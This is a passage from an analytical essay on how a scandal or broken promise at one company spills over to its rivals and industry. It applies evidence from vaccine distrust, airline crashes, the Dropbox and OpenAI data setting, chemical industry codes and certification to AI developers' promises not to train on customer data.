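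*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compares children born before and after the news, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with high support relative to those with low support. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that parents became less likely to consult health workers about a sick child, and that vaccination fell more among girls than boys, as it would if parents believed the rumour about sterilisation. The number of vaccination drives did not change in a way that could explain the result.

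This is strong evidence that one deception can harm honest people who do similar work, but it shows little about how long the harm lasts. The children in the study were born no later than July 2012, according to the researchers' conference slides (2020), so the study covers only about a year after the news.

Later evidence is mixed. *Collateral damage from violent incidents* reports that attacks on polio vaccinators increased after the CIA's campaign. It also cites surveys in Karachi and Pishin in which more parents reported refusing polio drops for a child in 2020 than in 2012. Yet vaccine coverage across Pakistan rose from 54 per cent in 2012–13 to 66 per cent in 2017–18, according to *The Last Mile*, a plan for a trial to increase vaccination. Distrust may have persisted in some places while better services reached more children elsewhere.

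### When rivals gain

A company's misconduct sometimes benefits its rivals. The economists Bosch, Eckard and Singal found that after a plane crash, shares in airlines that flew many of the same routes as the airline involved did better than shares in airlines that flew few of them. Some frightened passengers evidently switched to a competitor, while others flew less. Lang and Stulz found that when a company went bankrupt, its competitors' shares usually fell, but rose in industries with little debt and only a few large companies. Bankruptcy is not misconduct, but it too can either make investors worry about a whole industry or leave more customers for the remaining companies.

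Rivals seem most likely to gain when customers need the product and believe the fault was limited to one company. Listed companies had to have an auditor, so Andersen's clients moved to its rivals. But people in the communities affected by Madoff's fraud could put their savings in banks instead, and at least 27 per cent of the money withdrawn from investment advisers went there.

Rivals should be able to gain from a breach in the AI industry because it has a few large, well-known companies and many businesses now rely on their models. Anthropic, for example, gained users during the ChatGPT boycott. But the boycott was about a contract that only one of the two companies had signed. A scandal about a common practice would more easily damage other companies too. When Cox reported that contractors were reading ChatGPT conversations, Anthropic confirmed that it also used reviewers, so readers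 shocked by the practice had no obvious reason to switch.

The effect on rivals also depends on the offender's size. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with half the market commits a breach and loses a tenth of its customers, four-fifths of whom go to rivals. The rivals gain 4 per cent of the market. If general distrust drives away 5 per cent of their own customers, they lose 2.5 per cent of the market, so they still gain overall. If the offender had only a tenth of the market, the rivals would, at the same rates, gain 0.8 per cent and lose 4.5 per cent. Customers might well ignore a scandal at a small company, but the example suggests that large developers have good reason to worry about how small ones behave, and small developers to publicise the market leader's faults.

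### Dropbox and OpenAI

In December 2023, distrust of one AI developer hurt another company, although nobody had shown that either had broken a promise. Dropbox, which stores files, added features that used OpenAI's models to summarise documents and answer questions about them. Customers found a new setting called "Third-party AI", already switched on. Dropbox wrote beside it that its partners deleted the data within 30 days and that "Your data is never used to train their internal models".

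Many customers concluded that OpenAI was training on their private files, which Dropbox denied. Willison found the setting switched on in his account, and thought the features were sensible and the explanations mediocre. In its published principles, Dropbox ruled out training on customers' data "without consent". This wording was unfortunate because customers had not switched the setting on themselves. The customers who complained did not believe the text about training, though it was quite clear.

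Willison compares this to the rumour that Facebook listens through people's phones to choose their advertisements. He thinks the rumour is false, because phones stop apps from secretly using the microphone, too many employees would have to keep the secret, and Facebook has cheaper ways to target advertisements. Few of these arguments persuade people who have seen an advertisement for something they had just talked about. With AI, people have even less evidence to judge by, since developers reveal so little about their training data.

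He also worries that false accusations make real misconduct harder to punish. If customers already assume that every developer secretly trains on their files, they will learn nothing new from a true report of a breach. The share of business that the offender loses, *s* in the incentive formula, would then be close to zero, because the customers who care most about privacy would already have left and the rest would have stayed anyway.

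Polls confirm that distrust is common, but they do not show whether people distinguish between developers. In Ipsos surveys across about 30 countries, the share of people who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2024. In the United States, Gallup found that the share of adults who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. Both polls predate the boycott and the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since. A more useful poll would ask about each developer by name, before and after one of them had a scandal.

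### When distrust makes honesty pay

Distrust can encourage honesty, but only if a developer wins more customers by being honest than by cheating. Some invented figures show how this depends on customers' attitudes:

| Customers' attitude | Would trust an honest developer | Would trust a dishonest one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They believe every promise | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| They are suspicious but check the evidence | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
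| They think all developers lie | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

A developer gains most from honesty when customers are suspicious but open to persuasion. A bank that asks for audit logs is one such customer, and a developer that provides them may win its business over one that won't. Dropbox's angriest customers were closer to the last row, where customers respond to an honest company and a liar in almost the same way.

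An honest developer facing such customers gains little by writing a clearer promise, because a liar could publish the same words. It needs to offer something that is hard or impossible for a liar to copy, such as remote attestation. Willison noted in 2023 that people were much more comfortable with models that ran on their own devices, where they did not have to trust anyone's promise about training.

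Distrust can also put customers at a disadvantage. Willison (2025) remarked that, for customers, believing AI vendors' promises not to train on their data had become "a huge competitive advantage". If half the law firms in a city refuse to use AI because they don't believe the developers, the other half can work faster and charge less. But a firm that believed a false promise would be worse off than its cautious competitors, and might not find out for years.

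The remark also implies that a developer could earn a lot by convincing doubters. Every firm that stays away because of an unfounded fear could become a customer of the first developer to prove its promise, unless the proof makes customers trust the whole industry more.

### Industry codes

Companies that share a reputation can agree on rules to protect it. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members of their trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. In its first decade, the programme did not require outside inspections or set penalties for members that ignored the codes.

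Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Companies that joined already tended to pollute more than similar companies. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme is unlikely to work without penalties, because companies can join for the good name and then do nothing.

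Even so, the programme seems to have reassured investors. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. Together, the two studies suggest that the code made the industry more trusted without making its members cleaner, which O'Neill would presumably regard as a bad result.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger was partly more favourable. They estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme, but found that membership reduced accidents by more than half. An accident damages the company's own plant and attracts public attention, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on outsiders who may never notice it.

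An AI industry code on customers' data would probably have similarly uneven results. It might reduce security breaches, which often become public and embarrass the developer. It would do less about secret training on that data, which benefits the company and is hard for outsiders to detect, like routine pollution. The leading developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it works on safety and security and does not police promises to customers.

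The chemical companies' association later made its members hire outside auditors to certify their management systems. An AI code would need at least a similar requirement and a credible threat to expel offenders. That threat is hard to carry out in an industry with so few large companies, since expelling OpenAI or Google would leave much of the industry outside the code.

### Certification and common legal duties

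The dairy scandal suggests that official certification may fail when honest companies need it most. The government had exempted Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, from inspections because its products were supposedly of high quality. Foreign buyers therefore had little reason to believe the same government when it declared other companies safe.

Certification can work when there has been no scandal. In 2015, China began publishing the names of companies with the top rating for paying their taxes properly. *The Real Effects of Administrative Disclosure on Cross Border Trade* (2025) found that these companies' exports rose by 7.4 per cent relative to others. The effect was stronger for small and young companies, which had less reputation. The rating came from detailed tax records that buyers had no particular reason to doubt, and it singled out good companies instead of clearing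 suspected ones. An AI developer would therefore do better to seek certification before a scandal than after one.

Honest companies could also share a label. *The Economics of Collective Brands* argues that regional labels for farm produce can encourage members to invest in quality. But customers can taste a bad cheese, which soon harms its label, and they would not notice a broken data promise. A shared label for data protection would therefore be worth little unless inspectors looked at the training data itself.

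Companies cannot avoid a legal duty by staying out of a trade association. If the law required every developer to let auditors plant canaries in test accounts and search the training data for them, honest developers would not be at a disadvantage for paying for the audits. The duty would also cover the small developers that have the least reason to protect the industry's reputation. A penalty large enough to deter every developer would also give each one less reason to suspect that a rival was about to commit a breach.

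If Tirole is right about brief crackdowns, regulators would have to enforce the duty for years to restore trust after a scandal. The FTC's changing attitude to model deletion orders is discouraging.

Customers also have to trust the regulator. The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervised Madoff's firm and repeatedly missed the fraud. Using Gallup's surveys, Gurun and colleagues found that people who lived near more of his victims lost more confidence in the criminal justice system, but only among the better educated and better paid. If a regulator certified an AI developer's data practices and turned out to be wrong, the error could damage honest developers more than the breach itself, because they would lose their main outside evidence that they can be trusted.
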